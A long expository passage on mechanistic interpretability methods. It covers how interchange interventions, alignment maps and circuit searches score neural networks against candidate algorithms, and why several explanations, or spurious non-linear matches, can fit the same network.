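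Alpaca's own errors also lower the scores. A network that makes errors can reach 100% only if the algorithm predicts them, and none of these four algorithms does. A score can still exceed task accuracy, as the left-boundary model's 90% does, because a swap sometimes corrects an error. Restricting the test to questions that Alpaca answered correctly raised the two-boundary score only from 86% to 88%. On 1,000 questions that Alpaca answered wrongly, the score was still 71%, and the layers and tokens that scored well were largely the same as before. Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism in these cases and narrowly misses the right answer.

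Keeping only correct answers therefore accounts for two of the fourteen missing points. Errors may also account for some of the other twelve, because a swap creates a new combination of values, which Alpaca could get wrong even if it answered both original questions correctly. The rest may come from an imperfect rotation or from computation that the algorithm leaves out.

### When an algorithm fits only some inputs

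If a network makes no errors on a task, errors cannot explain a partial match. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10. In each layer, they looked for a subspace that behaved like a variable holding one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total.

The copies of a, b and c fit well up to layer 4, and by layer 11 only the total fits. In between, every algorithm is a partial match except the trivial one, which stores the total and describes no intermediate step. The S-model, which adds a and b first, fits better than the T-model, which adds b and c first, probably because GPT-2 reads left to right and so can use a but not c when it processes b.

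The researchers infer that the middle layers hold different quantities for different inputs. They therefore build combined models, which divide the inputs into groups and use a different algorithm for each group. For example, a combined model might add a and b first when a is small, and b and c first when a is larger.

The groups come from the results of individual swaps. Pîslar and colleagues take every pair of inputs and swap in both directions, using the subspace that DAS found for the algorithm being tested. A pair scores 1 if both swaps agree with the algorithm, ½ if one does, and 0 if neither does. For each algorithm, the procedure then collects inputs into a group, starting with those that have the most successful partners, and stops when adding another would take the group's average score below a chosen threshold. It assigns the largest group to the corresponding algorithm and repeats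 the process on the remaining inputs. When it can't assign any more inputs this way, it assigns the rest to the trivial algorithm.

The threshold trades off faithfulness, the IIA within the groups, against strength, the share of inputs that a non-trivial algorithm explains. Assigning every input to the trivial algorithm gives perfect faithfulness but no strength, while assigning them all to the S-model gives full strength, though many of the S-model's predictions may be wrong.

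The second task shows the trade-off. GPT-2 had to evaluate 64 expressions such as ¬(¬X ∧ Y). It could work from the inside out, or first move the outer negation inwards by De Morgan's laws, which turns this expression into X ∨ ¬Y. In layer 10, at 100% faithfulness, single algorithms explained at most about half of the inputs, while some combinations of algorithms explained 75% and one explained 88%. In that last combination, the layer represents the operator in front of X on some inputs, and on others the value of X after both the inner and outer operators are applied. At 80% faithfulness, single algorithms explained every input, so combining them added nothing.

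A network can score 80% for one algorithm while following it exactly on only half of the inputs. But some of the advantage of combining algorithms is built into the method. The procedure starts with the largest group of inputs that any single algorithm can explain and then adds to it, so a combination can hardly do worse than one algorithm alone. An input also counts as explained under the strength measure even when the algorithm's only variable is a copy of part of the input. The same swaps are used to form the groups and to score them, so some of the fit may be accidental, especially with only 64 inputs.

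Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, add a check for this. After discarding inputs that the network answers wrongly, they also group those that can exchange values successfully, but they then train a classifier to predict a new input's group. In one test, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. The proposed algorithm stores the position of the relevant statement and uses it to look up the answer.

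Gemma answered over 98% of the questions correctly, but only 24% of pairs passed the swap test in both directions. The successes mostly came from questions about the first three statements and the last one, and the failures from questions about the six in between. A classifier given only the position could select new inputs on which the algorithm scored 90%. This is good evidence that the network uses the algorithm on some inputs and not on others.

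A similar pattern can appear when the researcher tests for the wrong variable. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to compute (p and q) or r, where p, q and r are comparisons between tokens. They searched the middle of the network for the final answer and found a subspace with an IIA of about 78%. The subspace worked on inputs where "p and q" was false, where the answer equals r. A further search found that the same location carries r.

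The 78% score fits this explanation, because a subspace that perfectly matched a different variable would score roughly that much. If p, q and r are independent and each is true half the time, a subspace that carries r perfectly will score 81% when tested as the final answer. The model's output after the swap matches the predicted output whenever the source's r is true, and otherwise whenever "p and q" has the same value in base and source, which gives ½ + ½ × ⅝.

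High scores within a group can also be uninformative. Li and colleagues searched the activations of Llama-3.1-8B for a subspace representing the language spoken in a city. The subspace they found scored 14.3% overall but about 98% within a group of cities that nearly all shared one language. Exchanging the language of two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a subspace with no effect would also score high in that group. The group for the positional algorithm is more informative because the position varies within it.

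### One hypothesis, two variables

A single network can match one part of an algorithm almost perfectly and another part poorly. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, reports an example from indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with the other name. Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier described a circuit, or subset of components, that performs this task in GPT-2 small. The circuit has 26 attention heads, which move information between tokens. Some of these, the name movers, copy a name to the output, and others, the subject-inhibition heads, steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

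Senthil Kumar tested two variables of this algorithm on 200 pairs of prompts for each of three random seeds. The output variable corresponds to what the name movers send to the output, and the intermediate variable corresponds to what the subject-inhibition heads send to the name movers. The result for the intermediate variable is more informative, because swapping what the name movers send to the output is close to swapping the answer.

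He ran the same test on two other versions of the network, one condensed and one pruned. The condensed version is built in rounds. Each round removes the least important connections, then trains a small set of added weights to reproduce the original network's outputs through the remaining connections. A round counts only if accuracy on the task and general language ability stay within set limits. The pruned version has fewer connections than GPT-2 but the same weights, and is as accurate as the condensed version.

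| What the test swaps | Unmodified GPT-2 | Pruned, same weights | Condensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output variable | 99.5% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Intermediate variable | 64.5% | 73.5% | 93.0% |
| Random connections | 1% | 4% | 3% |
| Sham hypothesis, on another task | 1% | 1% | 0% |

The controls show that the baseline score here is close to zero, because the algorithm predicts a changed answer and a swap with no effect counts as a failure. The 64.5% for unmodified GPT-2 is therefore stronger evidence than the 70% for the midpoint model in Alpaca, where a random rotation scored about 60%.

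The gap between 64.5% and 93.0% is harder to explain. Training may have made GPT-2 follow the algorithm more closely. Or the unmodified network may already follow it but send the same information along other routes that the swap doesn't change. The pruned version supports the second explanation to some extent, since removing connections raised the score by nine points without any training.

The size of the circuit may matter too. The condensed circuit has 58 connections and the pruned one has at least 256. Cutting the pruned circuit to 58 connections reduced its task accuracy to chance in two of three seeds, but in the third it could still do the task and scored 84.5% on the intermediate variable.

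The condensed circuit gives the same answer as the original GPT-2 on 96.5% of test prompts, so two networks with nearly the same behaviour can have very different scores for the same algorithm. The difference in scores does not establish that their mechanisms differ. Across the study's tasks and models, most connections that remain after condensation already ranked as important in the original network, although Senthil Kumar cautions that this overlap cannot establish that they still perform the same computation.

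### When two networks have the same partial score

Equal scores do not show that two networks share a mechanism, either. Suppose Network A adds a and b first when a is even, and b and c first when a is odd. Network B does the reverse. Each keeps its partial sum in one place and the remaining number in another, then adds the two. Both always return the correct total, but they add the numbers in a different order on every input.

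If we test the partial sum as S on random digits, both networks score 31.7%. The scores are equal by symmetry, because replacing every digit d by 9 − d exchanges even and odd digits. But the two networks succeed on different swaps. When a is even in both the base and the source, Network A scores 100% and Network B scores 6.8%.

Two networks with lower scores can also disagree more often. If each scores 70% on the same swaps, they can differ on up to 60% of them, and scores from different samples of swaps set no such limit. Small differences between scores may also be sampling error, which *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses with statistical guarantees.

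Equal partial scores are evidence that two networks share an algorithm when both scores are far above what a wrong alignment would get and the networks succeed and fail on the same swaps. Even then, the evidence applies only to inputs where the swaps succeed and the variable changes. On the remaining inputs, the two networks can fail the same test for different reasons.

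## Several algorithms in one network: small networks trained on XOR

A perfect score can also leave open how a network computes. In the sum example, Network 3 matched both the S-model and the T-model, but only because we designed it to. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) reports far more of this ambiguity in small trained networks than the sum example suggests.

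They borrow the term identifiability from statistics. A method for explaining networks has this property if only one explanation meets fixed standards of validity, and lacks it if two incompatible explanations do. Two explanations are incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different computations. They may propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Explanations of different behaviours, or at different levels of detail, can be compatible.

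Interpretability researchers seldom say that they expect a single explanation, but their wording often implies it, as Méloux and colleagues point out. For example, Wang and colleagues wrote about discovering "the circuit" for indirect object identification.

### Searching a network exhaustively

XOR takes two bits, p and q, and returns "true" when exactly one of them is 1. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute it. The network has only 18 connections, which have 262,144 possible subsets, and there are 602 ways to assign separate groups of hidden neurons to two variables. A computer can therefore check every candidate, whereas a language model has too many to check.

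They tested two strategies. In the circuit-first strategy, they looked for parts of the network that still compute XOR after everything else is removed, then interpreted each remaining neuron as a logic gate. In the algorithm-first strategy, they proposed an algorithm, then looked for neurons that carry its variables and tested them with interchange interventions. DAS is also algorithm-first, but it searches over rotations instead of sets of neurons.

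The circuit-first search found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each. A circuit can have many interpretations because a neuron's activation is a continuous number and a logic gate's output is a bit, so the interpreter has to choose a boundary between "false" and "true". In one circuit from a similar network, a first-layer neuron counts as a NAND gate, which returns "false" only when both inputs are 1, if the boundary is at −0.003. If the boundary is at 0.321, it counts as a NOR gate, which returns "true" only when both inputs are 0. The choice restricts how one can interpret later neurons, but that circuit still has 24 consistent interpretations.

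The circuit-first search produced 45,543 explanations in total of one small network. None of them had to pass an interchange test, so this number is evidence against the circuit-first criteria but not directly against IIA.

The algorithm-first search is more relevant to causal abstraction. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, with at least one for each algorithm. A mapping is perfect if every variable has an IIA of 100%. They counted only minimal mappings so that nested sets of neurons would not be counted separately.

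### How one network can match two algorithms

The first algorithm, which we call the OR–NAND model, checks whether at least one bit is 1 and whether at least one is 0. It returns "true" if both checks succeed. The second, the only-one model, checks whether p alone is 1 and whether q alone is 1, and returns "true" if either check succeeds.

| p, q | p OR q | p NAND q | Only p | Only q | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
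| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither algorithm is a more detailed version of the other. The OR–NAND model's intermediate variables have the same values for (0, 1) and (1, 0), while the only-one model's variables differ between these inputs. The reverse is true for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

A small network built by hand shows how both can score 100%. Its first hidden layer has three neurons: a copy of p, a copy of q, and K = max(0, p + q − 1), which is 1 only when both bits are 1. Its second layer has two active neurons,

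U = max(0, p − K) and W = max(0, q − K),

and the network returns "true" if U + W is greater than 0.5.

The OR–NAND model fits the first layer. We align OR with the copies of p and q together, and NAND with K, which is 0 when NAND is 1. With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), swapping NAND changes it from 1 to 0, so the model returns "false". In the network, the same swap changes K from 0 to 1, U and W both become 0, and the output is also "false". The model and the network agree on every other swap too, because U + W is above 0.5 exactly when K is 0 and at least one of the copies is 1.

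The only-one model fits the second layer, where U carries "only p" and W carries "only q". Suppose the base is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 1). Taking "only q" from the source makes both of the model's variables 1, which never happens on an ordinary input, and the model returns "true". Taking W from the source in the network makes U and W both 1, so their sum is 2 and the output is also "true". In general, U + W exceeds 0.5 whenever at least one neuron is 1, which is when the model returns "true".

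Both descriptions are therefore correct about the effects of interventions. The network computes K and then uses it to compute U and W, and a more detailed algorithm could include all of these steps. Explanations that are incompatible in Méloux and colleagues' sense need not contradict each other, but neither description is the only algorithm of its kind in the network.

Some of the explanations they count differ even less. In another XOR network, they tested 56 formulas and found perfect mappings for four:

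- (p OR q) AND NOT (p AND q)
- NOT ((p AND q) OR NOT (p OR q))
- the second formula, combined by AND with (p OR q)
- a variant of the second formula that includes NOT (p OR q) twice

The second formula is the first with "true" and "false" swapped in both intermediate variables. Interchange interventions cannot distinguish the two formulas, because they copy activations regardless of which value each one stands for. The last two formulas add a redundant step. One could reasonably say that this network matches one algorithm, written in four ways and located in several places. The other 52 formulas failed, so an interchange test restricted to whole neurons can still exclude most candidates.

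The test in these experiments is also fairly weak. Apart from the noise added to them, XOR has only four inputs, and so only 16 pairs of base and source. Méloux and colleagues' definition of IIA swaps only one variable at a time, so some of the 159 mappings might fail a test that swapped several variables together.

### Larger networks and harder tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on networks trained to compute various logic gates. As each hidden layer grew from two to five neurons, the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

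The circuit figures are underestimates because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components. The search was limited in this way because a network with five neurons per hidden layer has 40 connections, which gives about a trillion subsets.

Training a network on several gates at once had the opposite effect. With three neurons per hidden layer, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then did not change significantly as more were added. Méloux and colleagues had expected the fall, because a network trained on more gates has less spare capacity. Language models are large but also perform many tasks, so it is unclear whether their size or the number of tasks has the greater effect.

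Adding noise during training made no significant difference to the algorithm-first results. In the circuit-first search, it reduced the number of circuits but increased the total number of interpretations. The networks might also have had several explanations because training stopped before they implemented their gates exactly. Méloux and colleagues varied the stopping point and concluded that training could reduce the number of explanations but was unlikely to leave only one.

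They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. It had two layers of 128 neurons followed by layers of three. They searched only the small final part and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209, because each circuit in the final part can be joined to it. So ambiguity can occur with real images, but the task is easy and the part they searched was no larger than the XOR networks. They only counted circuits here and did not test any algorithm with interchange interventions.

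### What follows from a shared match

In the sum example, Networks 1 and 3 both matched the S-model, but only Network 3 also matched the T-model. Similarly, two XOR networks can both match the OR–NAND model and still compute XOR in different ways.

The hand-built network above has five active hidden neurons. A simpler network has only two, which compute p + q and K, and it returns "true" if (p + q) − 2K is greater than 0.5. It matches the OR–NAND model perfectly, with p + q encoding OR and K encoding NAND. But its hidden layer cannot match the only-one model, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same activations there, while the only-one model assigns them different values.

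Both networks score 100% for the OR–NAND model. Testing more swaps of the same variables would not reveal the difference between them, but testing the only-one model does.

The trained networks may contain a similar pair. The network with 159 mappings matched both algorithms. In the network tested on 56 formulas, all four successful formulas were built from p AND q and p OR q, and none was the only-one formula. If the two searches were equally thorough, both networks, which have the same shape, match the AND/OR algorithm, but only the first also matches the only-one algorithm.

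The two hand-built networks are still mechanistically equivalent with respect to the OR–NAND model, which is enough for someone who only wants to know whether K has the same effect in both. But a match is evidence of a broader similarity only to the extent that a network working differently would have failed the test. When a single network can pass the test for several algorithms, a match may be weak evidence of that similarity.

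Comparing all the algorithms that each network matches would provide better evidence. For XOR, a researcher can test all 56 formulas on both networks, and any formula that fits only one of them reveals a difference. This is harder for larger tasks, because there is no systematic way to list the candidate algorithms. The researchers who tested Alpaca chose their four algorithms by hand.

Finding one algorithm in several places in a network is less of a problem for this kind of comparison, because the alignment can differ between the two networks. Location matters more for transferring an edit from one network to the other.

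### Must an explanation be unique?

Méloux and colleagues allow that explanations may not need to be unique for some purposes. If one explanation lets an engineer predict and control a network, a second that does so equally well need not be a problem. They argue that having several explanations becomes a problem when interpretability is supposed to provide understanding. They also consider that a unique explanation may be unattainable without further constraints, since several valid theories coexist in some sciences.

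Whether the two hand-built XOR networks compute in the same way depends on the purpose of the comparison. An engineer can make either network return "false" on (0, 1) by setting K to 1, and the OR–NAND model is enough to predict the result. Suppose she instead wants to change the answer for (1, 0) but not for (0, 1). In the five-neuron network, she can do this by holding U at 0. In the two-neuron network, no rule for editing the hidden layer can do this, because the layer has the same values for both inputs. The OR–NAND model, which both networks share, is not enough to predict this difference.

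*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a follow-up from the same group, takes a pragmatic view but argues that it still requires a precise standard. Its title refers to a brain scan from 2009 in which standard statistical methods appeared to find responses to photographs in a dead fish. The paper treats an explanation e as a model that answers questions about what the network would do, and defines its error as

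L(e) = E[ D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q) ],

where q is a question drawn from a chosen distribution and D measures how far apart the answers are. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore. IIA is a special case, equal to 1 − L(e) when the questions are random interchange interventions and each wrong answer counts as an error of one.

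Under this definition, people can disagree about which questions and candidate explanations to include, but once they have fixed these, whether one explanation fits best is a factual matter. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise argues that realists, who believe that a network implements one true algorithm, may be right but still need evidence that singles it out. When several explanations fit equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one arbitrarily.

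### Preferring simple or complete explanations

When several explanations succeed, one response is to prefer the simplest. This would exclude the two XOR formulas with a redundant step, but it would not decide between the OR–NAND and only-one models, which both have two intermediate variables.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a small example in which simplicity cannot single out one circuit. A network copies its one-bit input into two neurons and returns "true" if either copy is 1. Removing either copy leaves the output unchanged, so the left copy alone, the right copy alone, and both together are all perfect circuits. Preferring smaller circuits rules out the pair, but the two single copies are symmetrical, so no reasonable measure of simplicity can rank one above the other.

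An intervention can distinguish these circuits. If the input is 0 and we set the left copy to 1, the network returns "true", but the circuit with only the right copy predicts "false". Setting the right copy to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only the left copy. Only the circuit with both copies predicts every result. Setting a copy to 1 is the same as taking its value from a source input of 1, so interchange interventions can resolve ambiguities that remain after removing components. They don't always resolve all of them, as the 159 mappings show, and in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

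Another option is to train the network to be sparse, so that it uses fewer connections or activations. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* tested this on small networks trained on Boolean tasks. Using methods that induce sparsity correlated only weakly with having a unique circuit. Widening the hidden layers significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits, as Méloux and colleagues had also found.

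A stricter alternative requires an explanation to account for every component. Méloux and colleagues suggest adding further constraints from causal abstraction to the criteria. In the five-neuron network, we could require that every neuron belong to some variable, and that every variable and the final output match after each swap. The OR–NAND model passes if we assign U, W and the output neuron to its final answer. The only-one model fails because every way of assigning K can cause a mismatch. K affects both U and W, so swapping it along with either variable can disturb the other, and assigning it to an input or to the final answer also produces wrong intermediate values.

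The stricter test therefore selects one of the two algorithms in this case. It is much harder to apply to a language model, because most components do work unrelated to the task under study and a complete explanation may be too complicated to understand.

A weaker version tests whether the components outside a circuit matter. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post in a series on choosing between circuits, swaps activations between two inputs in a toy network. Several circuits tied when scored on whether they could restore the correct behaviour, or disrupt it when corrupted. Applying the same swaps to the rest of the network gave one set of neurons the highest score, but circuits with those same neurons and different connections remained tied.

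### From toy networks to language models

Later studies have also found several circuits for one behaviour in language models, so the XOR results may matter beyond tiny networks with four possible inputs. However, the studies disagree about how different these circuits are.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examined Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the inputs varied but the task stayed the same, the search found circuits with different components that were functionally interchangeable. This suggests that counting circuits can overestimate the number of mechanisms. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices an analyst has to make and found that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable. The studies used different procedures, so both could be right about the circuits they found.

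*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) extends exhaustive search to pretrained language models from three families by testing every subset of a selected group of neurons on questions in ordinary language. Alternative subsets were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Results from low-confidence answers may therefore overstate how ambiguous a model is on other questions.

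Some of the variation between circuits could also come from the measurements. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that a component's measured causal effect varies greatly from one input to another, and that methods for finding circuits amplify this variation. Two searches may therefore return different circuits because they used different samples of inputs, even if more data would favour one of the circuits. More data cannot break the ties in the XOR networks, because the searches were exhaustive and the tied explanations fit perfectly.

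These studies of language models concern which components carry out a behaviour, and most do not test whether the same network matches several named algorithms. For large models, there is therefore better evidence that circuits are not unique than that several algorithms fit the same network. Larger models have many more places where an algorithm could fit, but their tasks also have many more inputs on which a wrong algorithm could fail. Whether several algorithms fit also depends on the alignment maps used, and Méloux and colleagues matched variables only to sets of neurons.

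## Unrestricted alignment maps: untrained networks that pass the test

DAS uses only rotations to locate an algorithm's variables in a network, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible alignment map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (NeurIPS 2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues prove that if any such map is allowed, then under five assumptions a network that solves a task matches every algorithm that solves it. They also trained flexible maps on real networks, and some of the networks passed the interchange test while still untrained.

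### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns interchange interventions, so every value that the experimenter swaps in must be one that some source input produces. It makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network prefer that answer to all others.
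4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have a neuron to itself, the neurons come in the same order as the algorithm's steps, and every layer has at least one neuron left over.
5. The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm on every ordinary input.

The first assumption holds for text and digital images. In theory, it fails for the equality network, whose inputs are vectors of real numbers. The third can fail in language models, because a model with a large vocabulary may be unable to rank some tokens first, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice. The fourth is easy to meet when the network is large and the algorithm has only a few variables.

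Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely never merges different inputs, so it satisfies the second assumption. This assumption looks the most demanding, since neural networks contain many steps that could merge inputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove a similar result that also covers trained models. They treat the distance between the activations for two prompts as a function of the network's weights. This function is smooth enough that, unless it is zero for all weights, random weights have zero probability of making it zero. Gradient descent does not move the weights to values that make it zero either.

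Nikolaou and colleagues also made billions of comparisons in six language models and found no two prompts with the same activations. Their theorem applies to the last token's activations alone, so in principle those activations determine the entire prompt. Both proofs treat activations as exact real numbers, so coarse rounding could still give different inputs the same activations.

### How a flexible map produces a match

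Suppose a network adds three digits correctly, and its middle layer has different activations for each of the 1,000 possible inputs. We want to make it match the S-model, regardless of how it adds.

We start with a map that writes a complete label for the input into every new coordinate. The activations for (1, 2, 3) become 123, 123, 123, and those for (4, 5, 9) become 459, 459, 459. We assign the first coordinate to S and the second to the copy of c, and leave the third unused. Each assigned coordinate then determines the value of its variable. For example, if the first coordinate is 459, S is 9.

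Let (1, 2, 3) be the base and (4, 5, 9) the source, and swap S. The coordinates become 459, 123, 123. No ordinary input produces this combination, because an ordinary input gives every coordinate the same label, so we are still free to choose which activations the combination stands for. The S-model predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, so we choose activations that make the remaining layers return 12.

The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Moving them slightly leaves the answer at 12, so there are infinitely many, and we can give every combination of labels its own activations, which keeps the map invertible. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer, because an algorithm's variables may lie in different layers. It always leaves at least one coordinate unswapped to preserve information about earlier variables.

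In this example, the map does the addition. It combines the 4 and 5 from one label with the 3 from another, and the network only converts the chosen activations into an answer. On ordinary inputs, converting the activations into labels and back has no effect, so the network's normal behaviour doesn't reveal that the map is doing the addition. A rotation has much less freedom, because its effect on enough ordinary activations determines its effect on every mixture of them.

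Sutter and colleagues call this "a form of extreme overfitting", because the map depends on complete knowledge of the activations and the rest of the network. But the result satisfies the definition of causal abstraction for these interventions. The map would also pass the stricter checks that Erik discussed, comparing intermediate variables and swapping several at once, because the proof covers both.

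The fifth assumption is needed only when nothing is swapped. The map then cancels out and the network gives its usual answer, which has to be correct. When the base and source differ, the map can supply the correct answer even if the network cannot add. A network that fails the task could therefore have an IIA of 100% on swaps between different inputs. It would not satisfy the definition of causal abstraction, which also requires agreement when nothing is swapped, but IIA alone would not reveal this.

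### When the layer has lost information

The proof depends on the second assumption. Network 2 breaks it because its middle layer holds only a and b + c, and as we saw, this layer cannot match the S-model perfectly. For example, the bases (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) produce the same activations there, so if we take S from the source (0, 0, 0), any alignment map, however flexible, gives the same result for both. The S-model predicts 0 for the first base and 1 for the second.

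Adding one dead neuron to Network 2 removes this protection. Suppose the new neuron holds b and affects nothing. The layer now holds a, T and b, where T = b + c, and the output is still a + T. We can choose a map that forms three coordinates,

S = a + b, c = T − b, and b itself.

To convert back, it sets a to S − b and T to c + b. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 9), swapping S gives the coordinates 9, 3 and 2. Converting back sets a to 7 and T to 5, and the network returns 12, as the S-model predicts. In general, the output is the source's S plus the base's c, so the S-model gets a perfect score.

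The network still adds b and c first, and the dead neuron still does nothing. A map that is flexible enough can thus mislead us as a probe can, by relying on information that the network doesn't use. The map in this example is even linear, though not a rotation, and *Parasite Features* (2026) reports spurious matches under linear maps in trained networks.

### Three kinds of map on the equality task

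The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that gradient descent can find it. To test whether it can, Sutter and colleagues returned to the hierarchical equality task and its three algorithms, using a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons.

They compared three kinds of map. The first kept the original neurons and searched for the best set for each variable, adding one neuron at a time. The second was linear, as in DAS. The third was a non-linear map called a reversible residual network, or RevNet. Each layer of a RevNet splits the activations into two halves and adds to each half the output of a small neural network that reads the other. Subtracting the same quantities in reverse order undoes the step, so the map is invertible however complicated the small networks are. More or wider layers make the map more flexible.

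Sutter and colleagues trained each map on 1.28 million swaps and scored it on 10,000 others. With linear maps, the both-equalities and left-equality algorithms matched the network much less well in layer 3 than in earlier layers, as in the original DAS experiment. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, both algorithms scored close to 100% in every layer.

The low linear score in layer 3 is still evidence that no rotation separates E₁ from E₂ there, but it does not show that the layer has lost them. Sutter and colleagues looked for collisions among 1.28 million inputs, repeated the search with ten random seeds, and found none. They also measured the distances between activations for different inputs. The table gives the smallest distances, averaged over the ten seeds.

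| Where | Pairs with the same E₁ and E₂ | Pairs that differ in E₁ or E₂ | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.085 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Layer 1 | 0.00057 | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| Layer 2 | 0.00045 | 0.012 | 0.032 |
| Layer 3 | 0.00033 | 0.015 | 0.089 |

From layer 1 to layer 3, the network moves inputs with different answers further apart. Inputs that differ in E₁ or E₂ also remain distinct. In layer 3, the smallest distance between two such inputs is about 45 times the smallest distance between two inputs that share both values. A flexible map can probably use these differences to recover the two equalities, even though the network needs only the answer by then.

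The results for untrained networks are harder to reconcile with the usual interpretation of IIA. With the most flexible map, the both-equalities model scored over 80% IIA in layer 1 of a network with random weights. As training went on, simpler and simpler maps reached high scores. The original experiment, in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, found that rotations could not raise IIA in small untrained networks.

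The theorem does not cover these untrained networks, because they do not solve the task, but its construction suggests why they can score well. Random weights preserve much of the input, so a flexible map can learn to compare the objects and then choose activations that produce the right answer. The RevNet had enough data to learn something like this, since its training set was larger than the roughly one million examples that Sutter and colleagues used to train the equality network.

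### Language models that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues then tested four Pythia language models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, on indirect object identification. The models' developers had also released versions from different points in training.

The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. In "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the names appear in the order A, B, B, so the answer is Juana (A). If the second sentence began with Juana, the order would be A, B, A and the answer would be Kristi. Replacing the variable's value with the one from a source sentence that has the other order should therefore change the answer from Juana to Kristi, whatever names the source contains. The score depends only on which of the two names the network prefers, so guessing gives 50%.

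This algorithm is much less detailed than the circuit of name-mover and subject-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2. A match would show at most that the network has a variable for the order of the names and uses it to choose between them.

Only the two larger models learned the task, but with a non-linear map in the middle layer, the algorithm matched untrained models of all four sizes perfectly. The fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters scored lower than their untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, the activations of small models become concentrated in a few directions, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

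An untrained model's perfect score is odd even on swaps that should change nothing. If the base and source have the same order of names, the algorithm predicts that the base's correct answer stays the same. The untrained model can't reliably give that answer without a swap but does give it after one, so the map must be supplying something the model lacks.

The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet matched almost perfectly at every step Sutter and colleagues tested, including step 0. A four-layer RevNet did almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. The model may have been predicting common words and mostly ignoring context then, so its activations would have contained less usable information about the names. RevNets with one or two layers matched perfectly only later in training. The linear map came close to a perfect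 match only in the fully trained model, and its score roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task.

If we looked only at the eight-layer map, we would conclude that the model used the same algorithm before and after it learned the task. Checking accuracy on ordinary inputs is enough to reject this conclusion for the untrained model, but it doesn't help us decide between two algorithms for the trained model, because both predict the same answers on those inputs.

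### Where flexible maps fail

The training and test sets in these language-model experiments shared names but no sentences. Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on the 410-million-parameter model with different names in each set. The map then failed on the untrained model, while the fully trained model still matched perfectly with a non-linear map and fairly well with a linear one.

The map for the untrained model had probably learned how particular names affect its activations, which would not help with new names. The trained model has learned to treat names alike, so a map can use a distinction the model already makes. This is the study's best evidence that a non-linear match can reflect something about the network.

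New test inputs don't always expose a spurious match, however. In the equality experiments, the inputs were random vectors, so the test objects were also new, but the untrained network still scored over 80%. A map that had learned a general way to compare vectors could pass this test for the same reason a trained network can. Whether a generalization test is informative therefore depends on what the map must learn to pass it.

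The first-object model is another exception. Its only variable is a copy of x₁, and in the trained equality network it scored about 50% with all three kinds of map. The theorem implies that a perfect map should exist if its assumptions hold. To find out why the scores were so low, Sutter and colleagues measured IIA on the training swaps, where the map did not have to generalize. The map scored over 99% when trained on 1,000 swaps but below 55% when trained on 1.28 million.

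The RevNet could therefore memorize a small set of swaps, but it was probably not flexible enough to fit the large one. The distances in the table above help explain why. To match the first-object model, the map has to distinguish objects even when E₁ and E₂ are the same, and the activations for those inputs are extremely close together. It can ignore most of these small differences when matching the both-equalities model.

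In practice, a non-linear map cannot match everything. This RevNet distinguished the first-object model from the other two, as rotations did. But its failure could mean either that the network lacks the variable or that the map lacks capacity, and a larger map might give a different result.

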